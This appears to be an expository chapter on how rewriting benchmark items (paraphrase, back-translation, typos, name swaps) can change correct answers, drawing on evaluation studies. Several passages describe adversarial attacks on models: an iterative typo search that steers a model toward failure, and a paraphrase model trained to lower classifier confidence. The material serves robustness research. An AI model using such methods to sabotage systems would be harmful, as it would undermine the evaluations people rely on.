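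Two texts are loose paraphrases if they say about the same thing, and strict paraphrases if either can replace the other in the task without changing which answers are correct. "Which team came out on top?" is a loose paraphrase of "Which team won?", and in a benchmark about football it would also be a strict one. An evaluator who reuses the answer key needs strict paraphrases, and a model trained on loose ones won't reliably produce them.

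### Back-translation

Back-translation means translating a text into another language and back again. Take this item, whose key is "no":

"Museum entry is free for children aged 12 and under. Ben is 12. Does he have to pay?"

1. A translation program puts the item into Chinese. It renders the age limit as "12岁以下", literally "12 years and below".
2. A program translates the Chinese into English without seeing the original. It renders "12岁以下" as "under 12", as English translations often do.
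3. The evaluator stores the result with the old key: "Children under 12 can visit the museum for free. Ben is 12. Does he need to pay?"

The correct answer is now "yes". Neither translation is clearly wrong, because Chinese speakers use the phrase both with and without the 12. The program in step 2 translates from the Chinese alone, so it produces new wording but can't restore a distinction that the Chinese doesn't make.

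Translation into the other language can also add information. Chinese has no everyday word that covers all cousins, so a translation of "My cousin forgot the keys" has to specify the cousin's sex and whether the cousin is older or younger than the speaker. Translated back into English, the sentence may become "My cousin forgot her keys".

### Trained paraphrase models

Back-translation gives the evaluator no control over how a sentence changes. A syntactically controlled paraphrase network takes a sentence and a parse template, an outline of the grammatical structure the new sentence should have. Iyyer and colleagues presented a system of this type in 2018, which *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) cites. Given "The museum opened although the roof leaked" and a template that begins with a subordinate clause,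 such a network should write "Although the roof leaked, the museum opened". An evaluator can then test one construction at a time. But if the template has no room for a subordinate clause, the network has to omit the fact that the roof leaked.

Roth and colleagues trained a paraphrase model to attack sentiment classifiers. They rewarded it for lowering a classifier's confidence in the correct label, provided that the paraphrase passed several automatic checks. One check required a similarity of at least 0.8 between numerical representations of the original and the paraphrase, and another rejected the paraphrase if a separate model assigned a probability of 0.2 or more to a contradiction between them. The paraphrase model learned to soften sentences by adding "however" or "nonetheless" at the start or end, so the researchers added a rule against that.

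One of their examples is a financial report that net sales decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million. Four of the six successful paraphrases they print omit part of the old figure, as in "Net sales were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59." Read literally, this paraphrase describes an increase in sales, yet it had passed every check.

Similarity scores can miss such errors because they partly reflect shared words. In 2019, Zhang, Baldridge and He built PAWS, a dataset around this problem. Its sentence pairs share most of their words, but only some of the pairs are paraphrases. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain exactly the same words but describe trips in opposite directions. A program that judges paraphrases by word overlap would give this pair a perfect score.

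### How the meaning drifts

The table shows common types of meaning drift. The examples about shops, the thief and Sam are invented, and the sales figure is from Roth and colleagues. The voting question is from *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and the schools question is from *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

| Type of drift | Original | Rewrite | What changed |
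|---|---|---|---|
| Lost quantifier | "Not all the shops were open" | "The shops were not open" | Some shops may have been open, and now none were |
| Changed scope | "Only Ana said she saw the thief" | "Ana said only she saw the thief" | Ana now claims that nobody else saw the thief |
| Resolved ambiguity | "Sam told Lee that he had won" | "Sam told Lee about his own victory" | Lee can no longer be the winner |
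| Added constraint | "At what age can you vote?" | A question about the voting age in the United States | The answer no longer depends on the country |
| Dropped constraint | A question about the number of "District Community Day Schools" in a county | A question about the number of schools in the county | Other schools now count too |
| Altered number | "from EUR 59.9 million" | "from EUR 59" | Most of the amount is gone |

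Losing a negation is the most drastic error, as when "Which of these is not a mammal?" becomes "Which of these is a mammal?" Resolving an ambiguity is probably the easiest error to overlook, because the rewrite looks like an improvement. Chen and colleagues suspected this had happened when paraphrasing made their ambiguous questions about images harder to detect. The voting question is a similar case from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully. Sun and colleagues report that the added country made the original answer incorrect.

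### A pipeline with several checks

Large language models can follow instructions about what to preserve, and evaluators can use other models to check the result. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, rewrote questions from two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500. Each rewrite went through four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrites the question. The prompt forbids any change of meaning, intent or sentiment, and it includes one suggestion for variety, such as reordering the clauses or adopting a formal tone.
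2. A program counts the words that the rewrite shares with the original and divides by the length of the shorter text. The rewrite survives only if the result is below 0.8.
3. GPT-4.1-mini now acts as a judge. It has to answer yes or no to whether the two questions are interchangeable, with the same assumptions and the same possible answers.
4. A smaller model estimates whether the original entails the rewrite and whether the rewrite entails the original. Both probabilities must be at least 0.75.

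The cap on word overlap removes near-copies. "Who was it that wrote Dracula?" contains every word of "Who wrote Dracula?", so its overlap is 1 and the program discards it. "Which team came out on top?" shares no words with "Who won the game?" and would pass, but the cap doesn't check whether the two questions mean the same thing.

The judge's instructions amount to the strict definition of a paraphrase. Checking that the original and the rewrite entail each other serves the same purpose. If a rewrite drops a condition, the original may entail the rewrite but not be entailed by it, and the reverse can happen if the rewrite adds a condition. This check works more naturally for statements than for questions, which are neither true nor false.

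Five people then judged whether the questions in each of 1,252 pairs "ask the exact same thing". The table shows how often they agreed with the pipeline, alongside the figures from *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Agreement in *Same Question, Different Answers* | Agreement in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* |
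|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 460 | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 232 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| GSM8K | 380 | 92.4% | 97.7% |
| MATH-500 | 180 | 94.6% | Not reported |

### What the agreement figures measure

The percentages compare a person's judgement with the pipeline's decision. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* points out that they do not show how often two people would agree.

These agreement rates may also differ from validity rates, the share of accepted paraphrases that are valid. If the pipeline had accepted every pair in the sample, 92.4% agreement would mean that people rejected 7.6% of the accepted paraphrases. But the sample may have included pairs that the pipeline rejected. Suppose the pipeline accepts 60 pairs out of 100, and a person disagrees with eight of the acceptances and none of the 40 rejections. The agreement is 92%, but only 52 of the 60 accepted paraphrases, or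 87%, are valid.

There is also no baseline for the unfiltered rewrites. If people would have approved 92% of GPT-4.1-mini's raw output, a pipeline that accepted everything would also have reached 92% agreement. High agreement suggests that the paraphrases are good, but it doesn't show that the filters contributed much.

Errors also add up across paraphrases, as they do across substituted words. Faghih and colleagues had about eight paraphrases per GSM8K question. If each had an independent 7.6% chance of being invalid, about 47% of questions would have at least one invalid paraphrase. This would greatly affect any measure that requires a model to answer every version correctly.

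The two papers very probably draw on the same annotations, although the later one does not say so. Its 1,072 pairs split into 460, 232 and 380, the same counts as in the earlier paper once MATH-500 is excluded. The later pipeline used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini as judges instead of GPT-4.1-mini, which should have changed at least a few decisions, yet two of the three agreement figures are the same to the decimal. Those two may describe the earlier pipeline. The 97.7% for GSM8K also appears in the earlier paper, as the approximate result of requiring a second judge's approval. Counting the two papers as one human check is safest.

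The number of paraphrases that survived depended heavily on the judge. With GPT-4.1-mini alone, an average of 8.44 survived per GSM8K question. The average fell to 7.30 when Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5's approval, and to 4.37 when they used GPT-5.4-mini instead of GPT-5. GPT-5.4-mini therefore seems to have rejected about half of the paraphrases that GPT-4.1-mini accepted, far more than human judgements suggest were wrong. It must have applied a much stricter standard or made many mistakes.

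Strict filters can also change which questions remain. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* kept a question only if it had at least five usable formulations, which left 902 questions from GSM8K and 106 from MATH-500. If long problems with many conditions fail the checks more often, the remaining questions will be easier than the original benchmark.

### Two studies with lighter checks

Lunardi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write about 265,000 paraphrases, five per question from a single prompt. They applied no semantic filter afterwards and left manual checks to future work.

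Two instructions in their prompt could cause drift. One was to avoid negations. Exam questions often ask which option is not true, and a rewriter that obeys has to find a positive wording, such as "Which option is the exception?", or lose the negation. The other was to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". This is risky for HellaSwag, one of their six benchmarks, which asks the model to choose the right continuation of a context. If the context breaks off mid-sentence, a rewriter that completes it may give away the answer or commit the story to a different ending.

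Safarzadeh and colleagues tested models that translate questions into SQL database queries. They had GPT-5 write ten versions of each question and removed those whose numerical representations were too far from the original's, using a threshold they chose by inspection. They then ranked the versions from 1 (closest to the original) to 10 (furthest) by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original's grammatical tree into the new one.

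They showed GPT-5 the correct SQL query to prevent invalid paraphrases. In their published prompt, they asked for questions that describe the query's purpose and output, so GPT-5 was largely describing the answer instead of rewording the question. This may be why all ten rewrites of the question about District Community Day Schools leave out the type of school. Another question refers to an Elementary School District, and its rewrites mention a "DOC value of 52", a code from the database. A person would find this baffling, but a model no longer has to work out which code matches the name.

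A third example shows how drift can look like a model's failure. The original question asks which countries singers over 20 come from, and one rewrite asks how many countries they come from. The tested model correctly answered the rewrite with a query that counts the countries, but Safarzadeh and colleagues include this example among cases where the model could not produce a correct query.

Their human check covered 300 pairs, using the versions ranked 1, 5 and 10 for each of 100 questions from the Spider benchmark. Annotators judged more than 85% of the pairs "equivalent", rather than "partially equivalent" or "not equivalent". Every pair had already passed the filter, so this is a validity rate, unlike the figures from Faghih and colleagues. Up to 15% of the rewrites may have shifted or lost part of the meaning.

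The annotators found no systematic change in equivalence between the ranks. But with 100 pairs per rank and a validity rate of about 85%, the difference between two ranks has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The models' accuracy on Spider fell by more than ten points at the highest ranks, so the check could have missed a decline in validity large enough to explain much of the drop in accuracy.

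### Rewriting to escape memorised questions

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training, which is called contamination. Evaluators hope that a rewritten question will test the same skill without letting the model recall the exact text. They can also use the rewrite to detect memorisation. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares the original wording of each item with a paraphrase. A model that has the skill and hasn't memorised the item should do equally well on both, so a better result on the original suggests memorisation.

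Safarzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy on Spider, from 2018, fell steadily as the rewrites moved further from the original, while accuracy on BIRD, from 2023, hardly changed. One would expect this difference if models had memorised the older benchmark. Lunardi and colleagues found a weaker, not statistically significant pattern in the same direction across their six benchmarks.

These comparisons assume that the paraphrase is valid and no harder than the original. Faghih and colleagues add that models often fail on the original wording but succeed on a paraphrase, which memorisation of the original can't explain.

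Sun and colleagues measured how faithful rewritten items are and how well they resist contamination. They selected ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters that showed no sign of having seen five benchmarks, then trained copies of the models on those benchmarks. For mild contamination, they mixed the test items with 20,000 other examples and trained for one pass. For intensive contamination, they trained on only the test items for three passes.

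Let *M* be the clean model and *M*′ the contaminated copy, *D* the original benchmark and *D*′ the rewritten one. *R*(*M*, *D*) is a list with a 1 for each question that *M* answers correctly and a 0 for each that it gets wrong. *H* is the share of questions on which two such lists differ. The two measures are then:

fidelity = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D*), *R*(*M*, *D*′))

resistance = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D*′), *R*(*M*′, *D*′))

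Suppose a clean model gets six out of ten questions right on both versions of a test, but its results change on four of the questions. Its accuracy is 60% on both versions, while fidelity is 0.6 because six results stay the same. Resistance is high if training on the original questions makes no difference to which rewritten ones the model gets right.

These are the average results on MMLU, with resistance under mild contamination:

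| Change to the benchmark | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Back-translation through Chinese | 0.872 | 0.886 |
| Answer options in a different order | 0.814 | 0.891 |
| ITD, which adds context and rewords the questions and options | 0.836 | 0.899 |
| MPA, which also adds wrong options and reorders them | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New questions about basic facts on the same subject | 0.655 | 0.971 |

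Back-translation changed whether the clean models answered a question correctly in 13% of cases, but gave almost no more protection than leaving the benchmark unchanged. None of the 16 strategies meant to preserve meaning had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged benchmark on all five benchmarks. Writing new questions did better on both benchmarks where the researchers tried it. However, the new answers come from the model that wrote the questions, so someone has to check them. One new question asks how a neutralisation reaction compares with others, while the original asked only for its products.

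Fidelity does not measure validity. Reordering the options doesn't change the content of the correct answer, but it had lower fidelity than back-translation because models are sensitive to option order. Fidelity can also be misleadingly high, since an item that a model gets wrong both before and after the rewrite counts as faithful even if the rewrite is nonsense. Resistance has the same weakness, because contamination makes no difference to results on a question too garbled for any model to answer.

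On GSM8K, back-translation had a fidelity of 0.985, compared with 0.885 for adding irrelevant text such as a web link before the question. The back-translated benchmark had almost the same resistance as the unchanged one, most likely because translating the short, simple sentences into Chinese and back barely changed them.

In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured validity more directly by checking the reference answers of rewritten mathematics problems. ITD is supposed to keep the numbers and the calculation the same, but the reference answer was correct for only 89.1% of its GSM8K rewrites and 81.2% of its MATH rewrites. For the hardest MATH problems, the share fell to between 75% and 80%. At least 97.8% of the rewrites were solvable, so most of the failures were solvable problems with wrong reference answers. A reviewer who read only the new problem would not notice the error.

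RePro discards the original answer key. A language model rewrites the problem, often with new numbers, and another model translates it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A third model searches for a proof, which supplies the new answer. RePro kept only the problems for which this process succeeded, which were 88.3% of GSM8K and 59.2% of MATH.

A proof guarantees the answer to the Lean version of a problem, but the tested model sees the English version. RePro has a language model compare the versions three times and requires a match each time. However, it runs the comparisons at temperature zero, which makes a model's output nearly the same on each run, so the repeats add little protection. More reassuringly, Zhou and colleagues had people audit 2,400 problems rewritten by RePro and three earlier methods, and the auditors agreed with the automatic results in every case.

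### When the rewriter helps with the answer

Romanou and colleagues suspected that rewording by a language model can make questions easier, and some evidence supports this. Zhou and colleagues found that many models lost accuracy on RePro's rewritten problems but some gained, often because the new version clarified the conditions, standardised the notation or relied less on a diagram. A gain from clearer notation can hide the drop in accuracy that occurs when a model has memorised the original problems.

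The rewriter may also solve part of the problem. In the earlier template example, Maya starts with 24 stickers and gives away half. If the rewrite states that she gives away 12, the answer is still 17, but the model being tested has one fewer step to do. Given that she starts with 24, each version implies the other, so even a perfect two-way entailment check would accept the change.

Some prompts try to prevent this. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) tells the rewriting model to rephrase the question substantially, keep every number and the final answer, and include no solution. A ban on solutions may not stop a model from replacing "half of them" with "12", but because the numbers must stay the same, a program can compare the two versions and flag any number that is new or missing.

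Another precaution is to withhold the answer from the rewriter, since a model that isn't given the correct query can't copy a code from it. But the rewriter is then more likely to change the answer by accident, which Safarzadeh and colleagues wanted to avoid. An evaluator could give the answer to a second model and use that model only to reject bad rewrites.

An evaluator can estimate how much rewriting alone affects the score by applying the same rewriting prompt to questions that no model has seen, since memorisation can't explain a change in accuracy on those questions. If rewriting lowers scores by three points on new questions and by eight on an old benchmark of similar difficulty, at most five of the eight points are evidence of contamination.

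### When the rewriter, judge and tested model are related

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, judged them and was one of the 13 models tested. If it misreads a question, it may write a paraphrase of its misreading, approve that paraphrase and then give the same wrong answer to both versions. It would look stable, while a model that read both versions correctly would change its answer and look unreliable.

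A model may also understand its own phrasing more easily. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini was the most stable of the 13 models, but only by about 0.2 percentage points, and on TruthfulQA the larger GPT-4.1 was more stable. These results show little sign of a large advantage but can't rule out a small one. Adding GPT-5 or GPT-5.4-mini as a judge partly separates the roles, but both come from the same company as the rewriter and may miss some of the same errors. In the study by Lunardi and colleagues, GPT-4o mini was both the rewriter and one of the 34 tested models.

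Safarzadeh and colleagues repeated their Spider test with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as the rewriter instead of GPT-5. Accuracy again fell as the rewrites moved further from the original, and they concluded that the effect does not depend on the rewriter. The size of the fall may still depend on it, because the three models they retested lost between 6.2 and 8.0 points at rank 10, whereas with GPT-5's rewrites every model had lost more than ten points at the highest ranks. Both rewriters also had the correct SQL query in their prompts, so the repetition doesn't test whether the prompt causes drift.

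In a more direct test, two models would each rewrite the same questions and then answer both sets of rewrites. If each model does better than the other on its own rewrites, the phrasing probably favours the model that wrote it. If both do worse on the same set, that set is probably harder or contains more invalid items, and people should read a sample of it before using it to compare models.

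## Typos and other character-level noise

A short program can add typos to a benchmark, so the evaluator does not need a language model that might share the tested model's errors. Most typos keep the task the same because readers can tell which word the writer meant. A typo can change the task if it turns a word, name or number into another that also makes sense.

### Operations and noise rates

| Operation | Usually harmless | Changes the meaning |
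|---|---|---|
| Swap two adjacent characters | "friend" → "freind" | "united" → "untied" |
| Delete a character | "friend" → "frend" | "Dana" → "Dan" |
| Insert or repeat a character | "friend" → "friennd" | "6 km" → "66 km" |
| Replace a character with a keyboard neighbour | "friend" → "friens" | "24" → "25" |
| Change the case | "friend" → "FRIEND" | "CO" (carbon monoxide) → "Co" (cobalt) |
| Add or remove a space | "friend" → "fri end" | "nowhere" → "now here" |
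| Insert a look-alike character | Cyrillic "е" for Latin "e" in "friend" | The same swap in a web address, which now leads to another site |

A noise rate is the share of the text that the program edits, but authors define it in different ways. In a question of 50 five-letter words, a rate of 10% per word puts typos in about five words. At 10% per character, each word has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of staying intact, so about 20 words get at least one typo. A per-character rate of 2% would affect about five words.

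A per-character typo rate affects long words more often than short ones. At 2%, 22% of twelve-letter words contain a typo, compared with 6% of three-letter words. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, instead limit each item to a maximum of one to four edits. One typo affects a tenth of the words in a 10-word question but only a fiftieth in a 50-word one, so results from different studies are hard to compare without knowing how each study defines the amount of noise.

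### Why readers recover most misspellings

Only a few thousand of the nearly 12 million possible five-letter strings are common English words. A typo therefore usually produces a non-word that closely resembles just one word, and the rest of the sentence helps confirm which word was meant.

Recovering the word takes time, though. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006), 30 students read 80 sentences in which about 40% of the words had swapped letters. The students read normal text at 255 words per minute. Their speed fell to 227 when the swaps were inside words ("probelm"), 189 when they were at the end ("problme") and 163 when they were at the beginning ("rpoblem"). At these speeds, a 50-word question would take about 12 seconds without typos and 18 with swaps at the beginnings of words. The students answered comprehension questions accurately, but half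 said they hadn't understood a few of the words.

Replacing letters disrupts reading more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time tripled when dissimilar letters replaced internal ones ("prkylem") and quadrupled when they replaced initial ones ("fyoblem"). Comprehension also got worse. A test that replaces letters with keyboard neighbours may therefore be harder for people than one that swaps the same number of letters.

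The evidence for good comprehension comes from carefully chosen typos. Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, found normal comprehension in younger and older adults, but they swapped letters only in words of five or more letters, did not change names, and avoided swaps that produced another real word. Without such rules, scrambling letters can make a sentence ambiguous. A page by the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a British research institute, gives the example "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could mean that the sherpas had pitons and plates, or that the shapers had points and pleats.

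### Typos that change the answer

Consider this item, whose key is "yes":

"The shop is now open on Sundays. Can Ana buy bread there on Sunday?"

Changing "now" to "not" in "The shop is now open on Sundays" makes the correct answer "no", and readers can't tell that anything is wrong. The sentence has 25 letters, and each could become any of 25 others, so there are 625 possible one-letter replacements. A program that picks one at random will rarely choose this one, but an adversarial search that tries them all will find it. Restricting replacements to neighbouring keys would rule it out, because "t" is not next to "w". But a program that also deletes letters could still produce "The shop is no open on Sundays", which most readers would probably take to mean "not open".

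Numbers lack the redundancy of words, since any string of digits is a possible number. In the earlier problem, Maya has 24 stickers, gives away half and buys 5 more, which leaves 17. If a typo changes 24 to 34, the answer becomes 22, and if it swaps the digits to make 42, the answer becomes 26. In either case, a reader can't tell that the number was originally 24.

A typo can also turn one name into another. If a story is about both Dan and Dana, deleting one letter can change who did what. In formulas and code, even capitals and spaces may matter. Python treats "Total" and "total" as different variables, and the spaces at the start of a line determine which instructions belong together.

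A typo that forms another real word doesn't always change the answer. Maya still has 17 stickers if she gives half of them to a "fiend" instead of a friend. But spell checkers miss such typos, and some generators produce them on purpose. Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *NATURE*, imitate speech errors by replacing a word with a similar-sounding one, so that "let me watch a comedy video" becomes "let me which a comedy video". The request is clear only because the rest of the sentence makes up for the missing verb.

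Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people whether perturbed texts were understandable and kept their meaning, and they said yes for 94% of the texts. That figure covers both character edits and three milder word-level edits, such as repeating a word. The participants saw the original beside each text, which makes any typo easy to decode. A better test of whether people can recover the meaning would show them only the edited item and have them answer it.

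### Early experiments

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, added errors to transcripts of talks in French, German and Czech and had several systems translate them into English. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. One system's score on German fell from 34.8 on clean text to 9.3 when every word of at least four letters had two internal letters swapped, and to 6.4 when every word had one letter replaced by a keyboard neighbour. A German speaker had no trouble translating a scrambled passage that the systems turned into nonsense.

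Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, showed that even a single typo could change BERT's answer if a program chose it. They tried every permitted edit to a film review until the answer changed. One edit per review lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. Adding a separate model that predicted the intended words before BERT processed the review raised accuracy back to 75%.

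To keep the reviews readable, Pruthi and colleagues edited only internal letters and skipped function words and words of fewer than four letters. These rules would have protected "now" and "not", but they would still allow "a tired formula" to become "a tried formula", which no longer reads as a complaint.

### Typos and language models since 2024

The difference between chosen and random typos persisted in later models. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, attacked models on school arithmetic, general knowledge and other reasoning questions. Their program works as follows:

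1. It calculates which words in the question most influence the model's output.
2. It makes a batch of copies, each with one random typo in one of those words.
3. It keeps the copy that makes the model most likely to say that it can't answer the question.
4. It repeats the process until the question has the desired number of typos.

Four typos chosen this way lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 43.7% to 27.1% on GSM8K. Four random typos lowered it only to 39.2%. A careless user's typos are closer to random, so the larger drop is a poor guide to ordinary use.

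Gan and colleagues report no human check of the edited questions, and one of their examples shows why a check matters. The question asks which of four things an objective should *not* be, and the correct option is "Broad". The program changed another option from "Time-bound" to "Tie-bound". A business student would probably recognise the typo, but if the option is read literally, it is also something an objective should not be, so the question has two correct answers.

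But invalid items can't explain most of the drop in accuracy on GSM8K. With eight typos, Mistral-7B lost 24.5 points. Gan and colleagues also tested the 2023 version of GPT-4 on a sample of 100 questions with typos chosen to make Mistral-7B fail, and its accuracy fell only 7 points, from 88% to 81%. If the typos had changed the answers to a quarter of the questions, GPT-4 should have lost far more, unless it had memorised the original answers.

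*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent test, using random typos in 12 languages. Its typo generator, MulTypo, imitates typing on each language's keyboard. It is more likely to edit longer words and never picks a word's first letter to edit. It replaces letters only with neighbours in the same row, and it swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. Native and fluent speakers judged two thirds of its English sentences natural, compared with a third of those from a generator that didn't take the keyboard into account. In Arabic, MulTypo did no better than the simpler generator.

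Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. With one typo per ten words, the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%. Typos had little effect on recognising entailment but lowered arithmetic scores more. These models are far weaker than the best current ones, so the figures don't show how much typos affect the best models.

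The effect also varied by language. With one typo per ten words, the average score across the Gemma models rose slightly in English, from 56.4 to 57.5, but fell from 57.3 to 50.5 in Russian and from 47.3 to 42.3 in Bengali. Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amount of training data and the familiarity of the script. That is plausible, but the same rate of typos may also damage meaning more in some languages than in others. Their human judges did not assess whether the text was still clear, because they rated only whether the typos looked natural.

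### How typos affect tokens

Most language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, rather than as individual letters. "Problem" may be a single token, while "porblem" may be split into "por", "ble" and "m". The model then has to recover the intended word from fragments that seldom occur together.

Pruthi and colleagues found that splitting words into fragments, as BERT does, can help an attacker. A classifier that processes whole words replaces most misspellings with the same "unknown word" symbol, so different typos in a word have the same effect. With BERT, each typo can produce a different input, which gives the attacker another chance to cause an error. In the attacks by Gan and colleagues, the most frequent edit was an extra space, which a reader would hardly notice. They suggest that such spacing is rare in training data.

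Models that read individual letters also fail on typos, so the splitting of words into fragments is not the whole explanation. In Belinkov and Bisk's tests, keyboard typos reduced the score of a fragment-based German system from 34.2 to 0.6 and that of a letter-based one from 30.0 to 3.0. A more direct test would compare equally readable typos in the same words, some that split the word into many fragments and others that split it into few.

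### Artificial typos and real errors

People also make spelling mistakes that have nothing to do with the keyboard. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 real German errors and found that 34% came from the sound of the word and 32% from missing letters. One writer wrote "zieht" ("pulls") for "sieht" ("sees"), so real errors can also produce valid words with a different meaning.

To use real errors, researchers collect pairs of misspelled and corrected words and insert the misspellings into test items. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, took their pairs from Wikipedia's edit history. They collected 9,370 pairs for English and between 3,300 and 15,000 for each of four other languages. This method can change only words that are in the list, so they used a keyboard typo generator for a dataset made up largely of names.

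Zhao and colleagues compared these Wikipedia errors with MulTypo and the generator that ignores the keyboard. The table shows the accuracy of a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over languages:

| Source of errors | Entailment, 10% of words | Entailment, 70% | Arithmetic, 10% | Arithmetic, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator without a keyboard | 56.3 | 40.7 | 46.9 | 12.0 |
| Wikipedia edits | 57.7 | 38.8 | 53.3 | 16.4 |
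| MulTypo | 55.8 | 43.2 | 53.8 | 38.8 |

They describe MulTypo's effect as generally between those of the other two methods, but it was the mildest in 12 of their 15 comparisons. The gap is largest in arithmetic, where MulTypo has an advantage because it skips numbers. If the other two methods damaged numbers, some of the model "errors" under those methods were correct answers to changed problems. Zhao and colleagues also note that some replacements in the Wikipedia list change the meaning and so are not typos.

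Errors that people really make can lower a model's score more than random ones. In Moradi and Samwald's tests, BERT's score on question classification fell from 90.4 to between 76 and 79 with most random edits, but to 58.4 with common misspellings. The misspellings came from a fixed list, so they didn't affect the same words as the random edits.

Training on artificial typos doesn't fully prepare a model for real ones. Belinkov and Bisk trained a German translation system on scrambled words and keyboard typos, and it scored about 31 BLEU on both kinds of artificial noise but 15.6 on real errors. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports better results with a different mixture of artificial errors, which recovered from 20% of the loss caused by real errors in Czech to 50% in German.

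### Protecting the text that carries the answer

MulTypo skips any word that contains an entry from a list, which consists mainly of numbers written as digits or words. Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes the noise slightly less realistic. The rule can also skip words that don't need protection, since "weight" contains "eight" and "often" contains "ten". Typos can still change "not" and people's names, which the list doesn't cover.

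A more cautious generator could apply these rules:

1. Leave numbers, units, names, negations, formulas and code unchanged.
2. Edit only words of at least five letters, and keep the first and last letters in place.
3. Reject an edit if the result is in a dictionary.
4. Save a list of every edit for a person to check.

The dictionary check would catch "tried" and "untied", and the length rule would protect most function words, but strict rules leave few words to edit. The problem about Maya's stickers has 23 words and numbers, and only "stickers", "gives" and "friend" have five or more letters. A rate of 10% would require two typos, which is possible, but 40% would require nine. The program would then have to put several typos in each of the three words, making them unreadable, or report a rate it hadn't reached.

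### When spelling is part of the task

Pruthi and colleagues chose sentiment and paraphrase detection because changing one or two letters does not alter the label in those tasks. A typo can change the answer in tasks that depend on spelling. If the question is whether a sentence contains a spelling mistake, adding a typo to a correct sentence changes the answer from "no" to "yes". Similarly, deleting a letter from "definitely" changes its letter count from 10 to 9. A program can work out the new answer in both cases, so the evaluator can still use the edited items to test whether the model notices the change.

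The number of typos may affect an essay's grade, because a teacher may deduct a mark for ten but not for one. The kind of typo matters when the task is to judge whether a writer is a native speaker, because a mistyped letter means little but a word spelled as a learner would pronounce it may be evidence that the writer is not. For these tasks, the evaluator needs new labels from people who have seen only the edited text.

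## Swapping names and demographic terms

Many evaluators replace a name, a pronoun or the word for a group in a benchmark item and require the model to give the same output. The design resembles audit studies in which social scientists send employers matched job applications under different names. The original and edited items form a counterfactual pair, because the edited item is meant to show what the model would have done if the person had belonged to another group.

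Like other metamorphic tests, a swap test needs no answer key, but it is valid only if the swapped attribute makes no difference to the correct answer. If the attribute does change the correct answer, a model that gives the same output for both versions is wrong on at least one of them.

### When the attribute matters

Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, in *NL-Augmenter*, call changing names to those from different cultures "universally useful". Such swaps are harmless in many tasks, but swaps of names and group terms can also change the answer:

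| Item | Swap | Is the original answer still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "Maria has to solve 3*x* + 5 = 20. What is *x*?" | Maria → Ahmed | Yes, *x* is 5 |
| "A woman's haemoglobin is 12.5 g/dL. Is she anaemic?" | Woman → man | No, the usual threshold is 12 for women and 13 for men |
| "A woman's father has haemophilia. Did she inherit the faulty gene from him?" | Woman → man | No, a son gets his X chromosome from his mother |
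| "Whom did Queen Victoria marry?" | Queen Victoria → King Victor | No, Britain has had no King Victor |
| "That's so gay." Is the comment toxic? | gay → straight | Probably not |
| "A 30-year-old patient who is dying has a lot of pain. Should I prescribe opioids?" | 30 → 90 | Disputed |

In the last row, a doctor might say yes to both versions but start the older patient on a lower dose. In that case, the swap preserves the correct answer only if the answer key leaves out the dose.

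A patient's sex often has no bearing on the answer to a medical question. In *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), a model had to make the smallest plausible change to an exam question so that a different option became correct. In one question it changed a 24-year-old man to a woman, but the correct answer stayed the same. In another it doubled the patient's weight, which raised the correct dose from 1,500 units to 3,000.

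Whether a swap preserves the correct label can depend on how the benchmark defines its task. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) note in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* that some definitions of hate speech cover only attacks on minoritised groups, while others cover any protected category. Changing "women" to "men" in a hateful comment may therefore change the correct label under the first kind of definition but not the second.

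### Early tests on emotion and toxicity

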